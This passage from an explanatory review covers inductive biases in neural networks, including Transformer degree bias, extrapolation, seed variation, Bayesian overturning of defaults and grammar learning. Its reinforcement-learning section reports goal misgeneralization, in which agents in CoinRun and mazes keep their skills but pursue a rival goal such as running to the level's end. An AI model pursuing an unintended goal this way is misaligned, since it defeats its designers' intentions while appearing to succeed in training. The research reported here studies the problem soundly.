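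Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks in *Making Transformers Logical* and added a *mask* that encourages attention between chosen positions in the input. They designed a mask for each task, using knowledge of which features interact.

| Task | Ordinary Transformer, withheld inputs | With the task's mask |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three voters | 60% | 100% |
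| Sum of 15 products of three features | 4% | 99% |

The first two scores for the ordinary Transformer are about what the min-degree rule would produce, since that rule gets the XOR wrong and half the withheld votes right. The majority score had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points over five runs. Masks without the task's structure did not help consistently. Writing the structure into the initial attention weights didn't help with XOR, because training erased it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that designing the mask requires knowledge that may not be available in advance. The improvement therefore shows that designers can change a Transformer's bias, but not that the right bias can be identified from the training data.

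Two recent theoretical results concern Transformers, but neither proves that they learn the min-degree interpolator. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proves a generalization result for low-degree functions. The proof assumes an idealized learner that finds solutions whose performance changes little when the weights change slightly.

An input's *sensitivity* is the number of its features that would each change the output if flipped alone. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, on long enough inputs, a Transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs of sensitivity zero. Such a function cannot be parity (the XOR of all the features), which changes when any feature flips, or "output the first bit", which changes when the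 first bit flips.

The second case is surprising because "output the first bit" uses one feature and has degree 1, so it's about as simple as a rule can be by the earlier measures. Majority depends on every feature, but most inputs aren't close to a tie, so flipping one bit usually doesn't change the output. Transformers learned majority reliably in experiments. Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions unlearnable, but their proof is about random weights. The evidence that training doesn't overcome this bias is experimental.

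### Where the tendency weakens

Other networks learn a mixture of the min-degree interpolator and the true rule. Abbe and colleagues found this in ordinary fully connected networks with four hidden layers and in two-layer networks whose scaling lets the first layer change more during training. Large learning rates can increase the true rule's share of the mixture.

The bias can also weaken when the input contains few irrelevant features. In one task, a Transformer had to learn the product of four features with one of them fixed at +1. It almost recovered the true product when these were the only features, but adding a few irrelevant ones quickly moved it towards the min-degree interpolator.

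The order of the features can matter too. Language models usually let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues applied this restriction to Transformers, removed the explicit position information, and trained them on the product of two out of 16 features. When these were the first two features and training fixed x₁ at +1, the average learned function was 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂, so the true rule, x₁x₂, had slightly more than half the weight. When training fixed x₂ instead, the true rule had almost no weight. Restoring the position information reduced the true rule's weight in the first case to 0.17.

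When features can take more than two values, models don't always learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. In an example from *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024), the task is to multiply two whole numbers, at least one of which is always 1 in training. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits every training example and has a lower degree than x₁x₂, but random features models and Transformers don't always learn it.

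They also give an example with a simpler true rule, which always outputs 1. The feature x₁ is always 1 in training, and every other feature takes at least three values. A random features model with the activation (1 + z)² then approaches 0.4x₁ + 0.6 instead of the constant, so it would output 3 for x₁ = 6. The min-degree bias returns in random features models if the random weights are very small. It also returns if the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, which generalizes the coding of two values as +1 and −1. A network's outputs on new inputs therefore depend partly on how the input values are coded.

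### Inputs longer than those in training

The min-degree bias helps explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those they trained on. In parity, a feature that stays at +1 doesn't affect the product and acts like padding, so we can treat the number of −1s as the length. Suppose training includes only inputs with at most one −1. For k features, the min-degree interpolator is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k − (k − 1).

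On an input with s features at −1, this equals 1 − 2s. It is right for s = 0 and s = 1. For s = 2 it gives −3, but the parity is +1. Its sign is also wrong for every larger even s.

If training includes every input with at most r features at −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data, and this is the min-degree interpolator. Abbe and colleagues prove that when the target is the parity (product) of k features, the interpolator's mean squared error is at least the square of the number of ways to choose r things from k − 1. For k = 15 and r = 6, this lower bound is about 9 million, although the correct answer is always +1 or −1. When they trained fully connected networks on 15 features, lowering r shifted weight in the learned function from the product of all 15 features to products of fewer features.

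In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the case where training inputs vary only in the first few positions and test inputs also vary in others. The training data contain no information about the effect of the new positions, and Chen and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this setting. A random features model with the min-degree bias generalizes only if the true rule ignores all the new positions.

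The way a network encodes position can affect how well it generalizes from short examples to longer ones. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on position. If each position has its own encoding, the weights for positions absent from training stay at zero. If the weights depend only on the distance between two positions, what the layer learns about positions 2 and 5 also applies to positions 12 and 15. The layer then generalizes if and only if the true rule needs only distances that appeared in training.

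This condition can fail even when a task seems the same at every length. To copy a string after an equals sign, a network must look back from each new symbol to the original, and that distance grows with the string's length. Transformers with distance-based encodings learned to copy strings of up to five symbols but failed on those of six to ten. An encoding by Chen and colleagues compares each symbol's distance from landmarks such as the equals sign, and it worked on the longer strings. As with the masks, the designers supplied an assumption about how the task continues.

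Intermediate steps can also make a high-degree problem easier. The parity of 30 features has degree 30, but keeping a running product only requires multiplying two values at each step, which has degree 2. Lintilhac formally explains why such steps improve generalization for high-degree functions.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that when features are real-valued, a ReLU network's output soon becomes linear along every direction from the origin outside the range of the training data. This has to happen eventually, because far enough out each ReLU unit stays either on or off, but they found that it happens almost immediately beyond the training data. They also prove that for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to one over the distance.

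Suppose a network learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1, and beyond 1 it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point. At x = 3 it outputs 5, but the correct answer is 9. More examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there, but the continuation would still be straight.

If the true rule is linear, the network can extrapolate correctly, but only if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. Errors on new inputs were much larger when one feature was constant in training or some features took only positive values. The constant feature poses the same problem as x₁ = 1 in the earlier example, because its effect in the training data is indistinguishable from that of a constant term.

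Linear extrapolation and the min-degree bias are both simple ways to continue the data, but they don't always agree. The product of two real-valued features has degree 2 and curves along most lines from the origin, so a ReLU network can't continue it correctly even if no function of lower degree fits the training data. The extrapolation is linear because the network uses ReLU. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because each layer raises the degree. Xu and colleagues conclude that successful extrapolation in nonlinear tasks requires building the right nonlinear operation into the network or its features. For shortest paths in a graph, that operation is taking a minimum.

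### When simplicity helps and when it hurts

The training data often do favour one rule slightly, and then the network's choice also depends on how many examples it sees. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this as compression. If someone wanted to send the training labels to a recipient who already had the inputs, they could send a predictive rule and then whatever extra information the recipient needed to correct its predictions. With N examples, the total cost is

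bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule.

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits can use their colour, their shape or a set of faint watermarks. Only the shape will remain reliable later. Let the costs be:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Shape | 2,100 | 0.3 |
| Watermarks | 12,100 | 0.1 |

Colour gives the shortest message below 10,000 examples, shape between 10,000 and 50,000, and watermarks above 50,000. A preference for simple rules therefore hurts below 10,000 examples, because it favours colour over shape, but helps between 10,000 and 50,000, because it keeps the learner from memorizing the watermarks. Above 50,000, adding data of the same kind makes the classifier less reliable on new inputs.

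Marty and colleagues tested the colour and watermark cases separately, on images of digits. They varied the number of watermark patterns and how well each feature predicted the label, and recorded when trained networks switched from one feature to another. The observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted ones, though the networks switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts.

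They estimated how long a rule's description is from how quickly a network learned from the rule's feature alone. The theory therefore predicts how features compete based on what this type of network learns quickly, so its measure of simplicity depends on the learner. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) instead proposes a measure based on frequency and uses it to examine how the role of simplicity bias differs between kinds of image task.

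Common complexity penalties can also lead a network away from a simple rule. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with small networks that already solved tasks such as matching nested brackets, then let a search procedure alter their weights and connections. With an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights, or with only a cap on network size, the search moved away from the correct solution and fitted accidental patterns in the training sample. For two kinds of nested brackets, the final loss on test strings was 16% above the optimum with L1 and 21% with L2.

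When the penalty was the length of the network's description, the loss was only 2% above the optimum. A small weight can take many bits to write down. As a fraction, 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes more digits than 1/10, so the description-length penalty is higher for 0.02234. L1 and L2 penalize 1/10 more because it is the larger number. Description length doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly, and Abudy and colleagues had to use an evolutionary search.

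### Same training, different seeds

Two training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, can generalize differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated photos. Yang and Park reported a larger experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), using 278 small Transformers that differed only in their seeds.

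Yang and Park first trained the networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then trained each network to find the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every training example for this new task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups.

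After the first stage, all 278 networks had losses within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The median network answered 89% of unmixed questions correctly, and networks that failed on the mixed questions did as well on the unmixed ones as networks that succeeded. The loss was of little use for picking the networks that generalized best. Only two of the 15 best were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as expected by chance.

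Yang and Park traced the difference to how the networks represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates made no difference. They also trained two poor networks to copy a good one. Copying its internal representation raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Copying its outputs did not improve their accuracy, although their outputs now matched the good network's more closely. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically on familiar inputs and still learn to handle new ones differently.

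Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained Transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs succeeded on most of the longer sums, others failed on nearly all of them, and few fell in between. Single-layer models always failed, even though they added shorter numbers perfectly. Making the models larger gradually raised the proportion of successful runs. An average over seeds can hide the split between successful and failed runs, and a researcher who trains only one network at each size may mistake a lucky run for a sudden new ability.

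Both experiments used small models because training hundreds of large ones would be expensive, but Yang and Park reproduced the benefit of copying representations in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions. The 80 seeds of a model with half a billion parameters split into two groups, while all 80 seeds of a model three times as large learned to answer in the required format. Larger models may vary less on a given task, but harder tasks could make them vary again.

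## How further examples overturn a default

A learner that ignores the top-left pixel can discover its mistake only from a photo in which that pixel is not red, because the animal rule and the XOR rule agree on all other photos. Such a photo is a *disambiguating example*, one on which two hypotheses disagree although both fit all the earlier data. Bayes' rule gives the number of these examples an ideal learner would need, and experiments show that trained networks often need many more.

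### Updating the odds

Suppose a learner gives the animal rule odds of 1,000 to 1 over the XOR rule, and knows that a random 1% of labels are wrong. It then sees a cat with a yellow pixel, labelled "dog". Under the XOR rule this label had a probability of 99%. Under the animal rule it can only be a mistake, which had a probability of 1%. The photo therefore divides the odds by 99, and so does every later yellow-pixel photo with a swapped label:

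1,000 → 1,000/99 ≈ 10.1 → 10.1/99 ≈ 0.10

After one photo, the animal rule still leads by about 10 to 1, so the learner should treat the label as a mistake. After two photos, the XOR rule leads by about 10 to 1.

More red-pixel photos still leave the odds at 1,000 to 1, but they can help indirectly if the learner doesn't know how noisy the labels are. If they show that only one label in 10,000 is wrong, a single yellow-pixel photo with a swapped label divides the odds by 9,999, which is enough to put the XOR rule ahead.

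No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, because zero times any number is zero. Similarly, the basic form of Winnow cannot represent the XOR rule, so it would keep making mistakes no matter how many corrections it received.

Label noise raises the number of photos needed because each swapped label is weaker evidence for the XOR rule, and because some yellow-pixel photos will have unswapped labels by mistake, which shifts the odds back towards the animal rule. The XOR rule becomes more probable than the animal rule once swapped labels outnumber unswapped ones by a large enough margin. If the XOR rule is true and a fraction η of labels are wrong, reaching a margin of s takes s/(1 − 2η) yellow-pixel photos on average.

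| Wrong labels | Surplus needed at 1,000 to 1 | Photos needed on average | Surplus needed at 1,000,000 to 1 | Photos needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 4 | 5.0 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 9 | 22.5 | 17 | 42.5 |
| 40% | 18 | 90 | 35 | 175 |

Each photo divides the odds in favor of the default by a constant factor, so making the default a thousand times stronger only about doubles the number of photos needed to overturn it. Raising the noise from 1% to 40% multiplies that number by more than 40.

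Refuting the animal rule does not establish the XOR rule. If both swapped photos show cats, the rule "dog whenever yellow" explains them equally well, and the learner needs a photo of a dog with a yellow pixel to tell the two rules apart. The learner could also keep the animal rule and memorize the two photos as exceptions. An ideal learner gives a rule with arbitrary exceptions a low prior, but a large network can easily memorize a few examples.

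In this calculation, the effect of disambiguating examples depends on their number, not their share of the training set. Two swapped photos have the same effect among a hundred others as among ten million. But networks learn by reducing their average error, which a handful of exceptions in a large training set barely affects. Most of the experiments below therefore measure disambiguating examples as a share of the training data.

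### Agreement with the subject or the nearest noun

An English verb agrees with its subject, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims". A different rule would make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it, giving "my zebra by the yaks swim". In many sentences the subject is also the nearest noun, so both rules fit them.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small networks to turn past-tense sentences into the present tense, using only examples that fit both rules. Eight kinds of recurrent network, which process a sentence one word at a time, learned the task well. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, they produced the verb that agreed with the subject at most 4% of the time. A network built around each sentence's grammatical structure, which it received along with the words, did so 94% of the time.

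Both kinds of network could learn either rule if the training data ruled out the other. When McCoy and colleagues added sentences that supported only one rule, the recurrent network they tested reached 91% accuracy and the structured one 99%, whichever rule the sentences supported. So the earlier results reflected a default, not a limit on what the networks could represent. The experiment did not vary the share of these sentences, so it doesn't show how few would be enough.

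McCoy and colleagues also tried to supply the evidence through a second task. They trained a recurrent network to form questions from data that clearly supported a rule based on grammatical structure, while its tense data remained ambiguous. The rate at which it made verbs agree with the subject in the tense task rose only from 4% to 17%. It rose to 99% when the tense sentences used the same auxiliary verbs as the question data, as in "does swim" instead of "swims". McCoy and colleagues suspect that this larger gain did not come from a general lesson about structure, because the question data happened to include sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", where the verb agrees with the subject "zebras" and not the nearer noun "yak".

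In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how many further examples it takes to overturn a default. They used RoBERTa, an early Transformer language model, and varied the amount of English text used in pretraining, the general training that comes before a specific task. They then trained the model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither property, so the model could sort them by either the grammatical property or the surface one. The researchers built 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical properties with five surface ones.

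A disambiguating example had one property without the other, and its label followed the grammatical one. These made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data, so at 0.1% there were 10 in 10,000. The grammatical rule began to win at a lower dose in models with more pretraining:

| Words read in pretraining | Share at which the grammatical rule began to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
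| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | near 0%, with mixed results |

Most of the models could detect either property when it alone predicted the label. More pretraining mainly changed which property they relied on when both predicted it.

Even the billion-word model needed between 10 and 30 counterexamples in 10,000 to overturn its default. With 1% noise, 30 consistent counterexamples would lead an ideal Bayesian learner to abandon a default it had held at odds of 10^59 to 1. The model's preference is very unlikely to have been that strong. It probably learned much less from each example than an ideal learner would.

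### Evidence scattered through ordinary text

Language models usually learn grammar by predicting words, without labels for particular constructions. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether rare disambiguating sentences matter when models learn this way. The poverty of the stimulus argument, associated with Noam Chomsky, is that children must be born with a bias towards the right grammatical rules, because they settle on those rules even though the speech they hear contains almost no sentences that exclude the wrong ones.

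One of the rules concerns questions. To turn "the man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary and say "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A learner that moved the first auxiliary would start with "Did". Another rule concerns reflexives. In "the boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the girl, so "himself" is wrong even though the sentence mentions a boy.

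Yang and colleagues assembled training text similar to what young children hear and read. They removed the sentences that directly supported the correct rules, then made a second version with these sentences restored at their natural rates, about 0.2% for questions and 0.07% for reflexives. They trained small Transformers on each version and tested how often the models assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the incorrect one, where guessing would score 50%.

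| Training text | Questions, evidence removed | Questions, evidence restored | Reflexives, evidence removed | Reflexives, evidence restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 30 million words | 54.7% | 53.3% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| 50 million words | 53.8% | 54.1% | 65.1% | 62.1% |

Restoring the evidence raised accuracy in two of the six comparisons and lowered it in four, and never changed it by more than three points. At ten words a sentence, ten million words make a million sentences, so the restored 0.2% was about 2,000 sentences. Warstadt and colleagues changed a model's rule with far fewer examples, but those examples were labeled for the one decision the model had to make. In running text, a disambiguating question affects only a few of the millions of word predictions the model is learning to make.

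For questions, Yang and colleagues suggest a further reason. The sentences they removed were also complicated, and text without them may be easier to learn from. The models may also have had no firm default to overturn, since their scores near 50% on questions suggest that they didn't consistently prefer either rule. This difficulty comes from learning from little text and doesn't extend to current systems, since GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the same test.

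A model can still have evidence for a generalization after every direct example is removed from its training text. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, rewrote a training text so that no noun had more than one modifier of the kinds they studied. Models trained on it had no examples of phrases like "two fluffy dogs", but they still preferred the normal order to one like "fluffy two dogs" in 70–76% of test items. The preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", at 94% in the two smaller models and 80% in the largest. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that the preference did not come from how closely each type of modifier is associated with particular nouns, but they have not identified its source.

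In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence from earlier in training still affects which rule a model learns later. They trained a small Transformer on 50 million tokens of one language, then on 50 million tokens of English. In the English text, no other noun came between a subject and its verb, so the text was consistent with both agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun. The first text was equally ambiguous in one condition, while in the other, half of it consisted of sentences that could help distinguish the two rules.

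Accuracy on English test sentences, where guessing again scores 50%, was as follows:

| First language | No evidence in the first phase | Evidence in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gains are small for the amount of evidence counted, but the count overstates the evidence. The researchers included any sentence with a noun between subject and verb, even if both nouns were singular and the two rules gave the same answer. They also included sentences with deeply nested clauses, which are only indirect evidence. During the second phase, they froze the network's inner layers, so the later text could not overwrite what those layers had learned, as it could in ordinary training.

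The results for other languages are less certain than the result for English. On a second test, built from naturally occurring sentences, evidence in English raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Evidence in German lowered it by 2.5 points, but none of the effects from languages other than English was clearly different from zero.

The gain depended on shared vocabulary. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the English experiment but gave every word a different code in the second phase, which made English in effect a new language with the same grammar. The gain fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. When the two phases shared just 1,000 tokens, the gain returned to 5.8. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found with auxiliary verbs that evidence from one task affected another only when the sentences had a similar form.

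### The coin and the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The rule it learns takes the form of a goal, and two goals can earn the same reward throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to pursue the wrong goal.

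Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, made the agent much more likely to go for it, and larger shares made this more likely still.

The agent's wrong goal may have been to reach the wall at the end of each level or to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Moving the coin in training distinguishes reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, but a different test is needed to distinguish reaching the wall from moving right.

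Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) later reproduced the effect in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent trained with the coin at the far right usually missed coins in the middle. When they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. None of those training coins was on the left or in the middle, so the agent had extrapolated from coins slightly away from the far right to coins much farther away.

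An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a retrained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was no longer at the end. A program that chose at random among "right", "jump right" and "down right" collected it in 55.50%. The agent probably ran into most of its coins on the way, and its small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

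The 2% figure does not carry over to every game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of disambiguating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents needed roughly these shares before they pursued the intended goal:

| Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
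| reach the cheese | go to the top-left corner | 10% |
| reach the cheese | go to the dish | 1% |
| open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still earned high reward on ordinary levels and pursued the rival goal on the others. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A small region was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, so designers can't assume that the amount of variation that worked in one environment will work in another.

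### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested them on inputs where the features disagreed. The models had clear defaults. For instance, they were much more likely to classify a text by its sentiment than by shallow features such as punctuation.

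In a prompt, the user can correct a model by stating the rule, which a set of labelled photos does not allow. Si and colleagues found that an instruction, or labels whose meaning matched the intended feature, could change which feature a model used, but strong defaults were still hard to overcome.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, but newer models also sometimes settled on an unintended rule in the ConceptARC grid puzzles, where the demonstrations are likewise examples in a prompt. Those puzzles were not designed to measure how many further examples would have made the models switch rules, and they provide little evidence about tasks such as sentiment classification, where a model's default may already be the one the user wants.

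### What decides how many examples it takes

Under Bayes' rule, the number of examples needed to overturn a default grows only with the logarithm of the odds in its favor. In ordinary training, the share of disambiguating examples also matters, because training rarely finds the best possible solution. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can stop anywhere within a tolerance of 0.01 from the best average, it may stop with that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of disambiguating levels is no larger than the tolerance, some solution within the tolerance pursues the rival goal.

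The theorem shows only that training could select the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias. Training for much longer made the agent only slightly more robust in the game with the dish.

A designer can raise the share of disambiguating levels without knowing in advance which ones they are. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so training more often on high-regret levels makes the rare disambiguating levels more common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst regret over all possible levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward on any mixture of those levels is within ε of the best achievable.

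In their experiments, this kind of training needed a smaller share of disambiguating levels in most cases. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version they tried worked with 1%, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every share above zero that they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best achievable reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games. One version that used estimates instead did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. If disambiguating levels never occur, the method has none to select unless it can also create them.

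Selecting rare examples makes their accuracy more important. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there. A method that trains repeatedly on those levels would presumably reinforce the mistake. The grammar experiments of 2020 used computer-generated sentences with reliable labels, so noisier data would probably require more of the rare examples than those experiments did. If the odds initially favor the default by 1,000 to 1, an ideal learner needs an average of 2 examples to overturn it when 1% of the labels are wrong, and 5 when 10% are wrong.

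The share of disambiguating examples needed to overturn a default also depends on how easily the network learns each competing feature. Warstadt and colleagues found that most models used the grammatical property rather than sentence length, even without disambiguating examples. Capital letters at the start of each word, as in a title, were much harder to override. When the competing grammatical property was an irregular past-tense verb, the models pretrained on 100 million and a billion words reliably switched to it only when 1% of the training examples were disambiguating, while the 30-billion-word model needed 0.1%.

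It is hard to predict which feature will be easier. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes were usually guided more by shape than by colour, and that a cross attracted them more than any other feature.

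A feature that already predicts the reward can also stop a network from learning another feature. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents in two stages, each with its own goal object. If both objects were red, for example, the agent's preference for red grew stronger, but it developed a much weaker preference for the second object's shape than it would have if the colours had differed. The agent could already find the new object by its colour, so further training taught it little about the shape. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

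Agents also continued to value features of the first goal after learning the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. Bayes' rule suggests this happened because each second-stage maze in this part of the study contained only the new object, so still valuing the old one didn't reduce an agent's reward. The second stage taught agents a new goal without providing evidence against the old one, much as extra red-pixel photos provide no evidence against the XOR rule. To provide such evidence, a maze would have to contain both objects and reward the agent only for reaching the new one.

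## Evidence that counts against a default without contradicting it

A yellow-pixel photo with a swapped label counts against the animal rule because the rule gets that photo wrong. But a learner can also have good reason to doubt a default even when the default fits every label the learner has seen. That reason may come from how someone produced or picked the examples, or from what happened on other tasks.

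### Attacking the conclusion and attacking the reason

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of evidence that can defeat a conclusion. Suppose a vase looks red and you conclude that it is red. If its owner tells you that it is white, you have a reason to think your conclusion is false, which Pollock called a *rebutting defeater*. If you instead notice a red lamp shining on the vase, you have an *undercutting defeater*. Red and white vases both look red under a red lamp, so the vase's appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, though the lamp is no evidence that it isn't.

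The default of ignoring the top-left pixel rests on the background belief that a single pixel hardly ever affects what a label means. Suppose the learner finds out that the camera stamps a red pixel on every file. This explains why the pixel never varied and supports ignoring it, because a yellow one would probably just mean a different camera. If the learner instead finds out that the pixel is a flag for which of two conventions the labeller should use, the reason for ignoring it is gone, although no training label has changed.

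Learning that the yellow pixel is a flag undercuts the answer "cat" for a photo of a cat with that pixel, but it doesn't show that "dog" is the right label. The second convention might swap the labels, or differ only for photos that show both animals. If someone told the learner that yellow means "swap", that would rebut the answer "cat".

Bayes' rule can handle this if the learner's hypotheses cover the pixel's purpose as well as the labels. Suppose the learner assigns a 1 in 500 chance to the pixel being a flag, and a 50% chance to such a flag swapping the labels. The XOR rule then starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Learning that the pixel is a flag raises this to one half, and learning that it is only a camera stamp lowers it to zero. A network trained only on photos and labels never receives information about the pixel's purpose, so a person has to act on that information instead,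 for example by deleting the pixel or collecting photos in which the pixel varies.

### What the choice of examples reveals

Suppose a teacher has a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 in mind and gives 10, 30, 60 and 80 as examples. "Multiples of 10" and "even numbers" both fit, but it would be an odd coincidence for four random even numbers all to end in zero. If the teacher draws each example independently from the set itself, the probability of the examples under a hypothesis h is

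P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n,

where |h| is the number of members in the set and n is the number of examples. There are 10 multiples of 10 and 50 even numbers, so the four examples favour "multiples of 10" by (50/10)^4 = 5^4 = 625 to 1. In Bayesian models of how people generalize, this preference for the smaller of two sets that fit is called the *size principle*.

More red-pixel photos never changed the odds between the animal rule and the XOR rule, but each further multiple of 10 multiplies the odds by five, although it fits both hypotheses. This happens because the hypothesis now affects which examples the learner sees. Suppose a doctor wants to know which levels of a hormone are healthy, and every healthy patient so far has had a level between 50 and 60. Each patient multiplies the odds of a healthy range of 50 to 60 over one of 40 to 80 by 4, so two patients favour the narrower range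 by 16 to 1, and eight by 65,536 to 1.

All this evidence disappears if the examples were picked in another way. A teacher who chose round numbers because they are easy to say would be equally likely to give the same four under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 if the numbers were drawn at random from the whole range and the teacher only said whether each one belonged. Learning either fact is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the evidence against "even numbers" without adding a new example in its favour.

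Suspicion about how the numbers were sampled weakens the inference less than certainty would. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 99% chance that the numbers were drawn from the whole range and a 1% chance that they were drawn from the set itself. The examples still favour "multiples of 10" by about 88 to 1. Four hits in a row would be unlikely if the draws came from the whole range, so the hits are evidence that they came from the set.

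The same reasoning can give a learner evidence against ignoring the red pixel. Suppose the learner sees only examples of "cat photos" and has to work out which other photos the term covers. If half of all cat photos have a red pixel and half have a yellow one, and the examples are a random sample of what the term covers, then 20 red ones in a row favour the narrower meaning "cat photo with a red pixel" by about a million to one (2^20). That evidence disappears if the learner finds out that the camera adds a red pixel to every file, because the examples would then have red pixels under either meaning. The size principle cannot distinguish the animal rule from the XOR rule, because both rules label every photo and neither affects which photos the learner receives.

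### Three Dalmatians

Children face this problem when they learn words. A child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives another possible meaning, in the spirit of "grue", which is things that are dogs if first seen before next Monday and cats otherwise. Children seldom hear what a word does not apply to, so contradiction alone would rarely rule out a meaning that is too broad.

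Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people use the size principle here. They showed adults one or three objects with an invented name such as "fep", then asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 objects. For each set of examples, two of the 24 matched at the narrowest level (other Dalmatians), two at the everyday level (other dogs) and four at a broader level (other animals). The other 16 were vehicles and vegetables, which were the examples in other trials.

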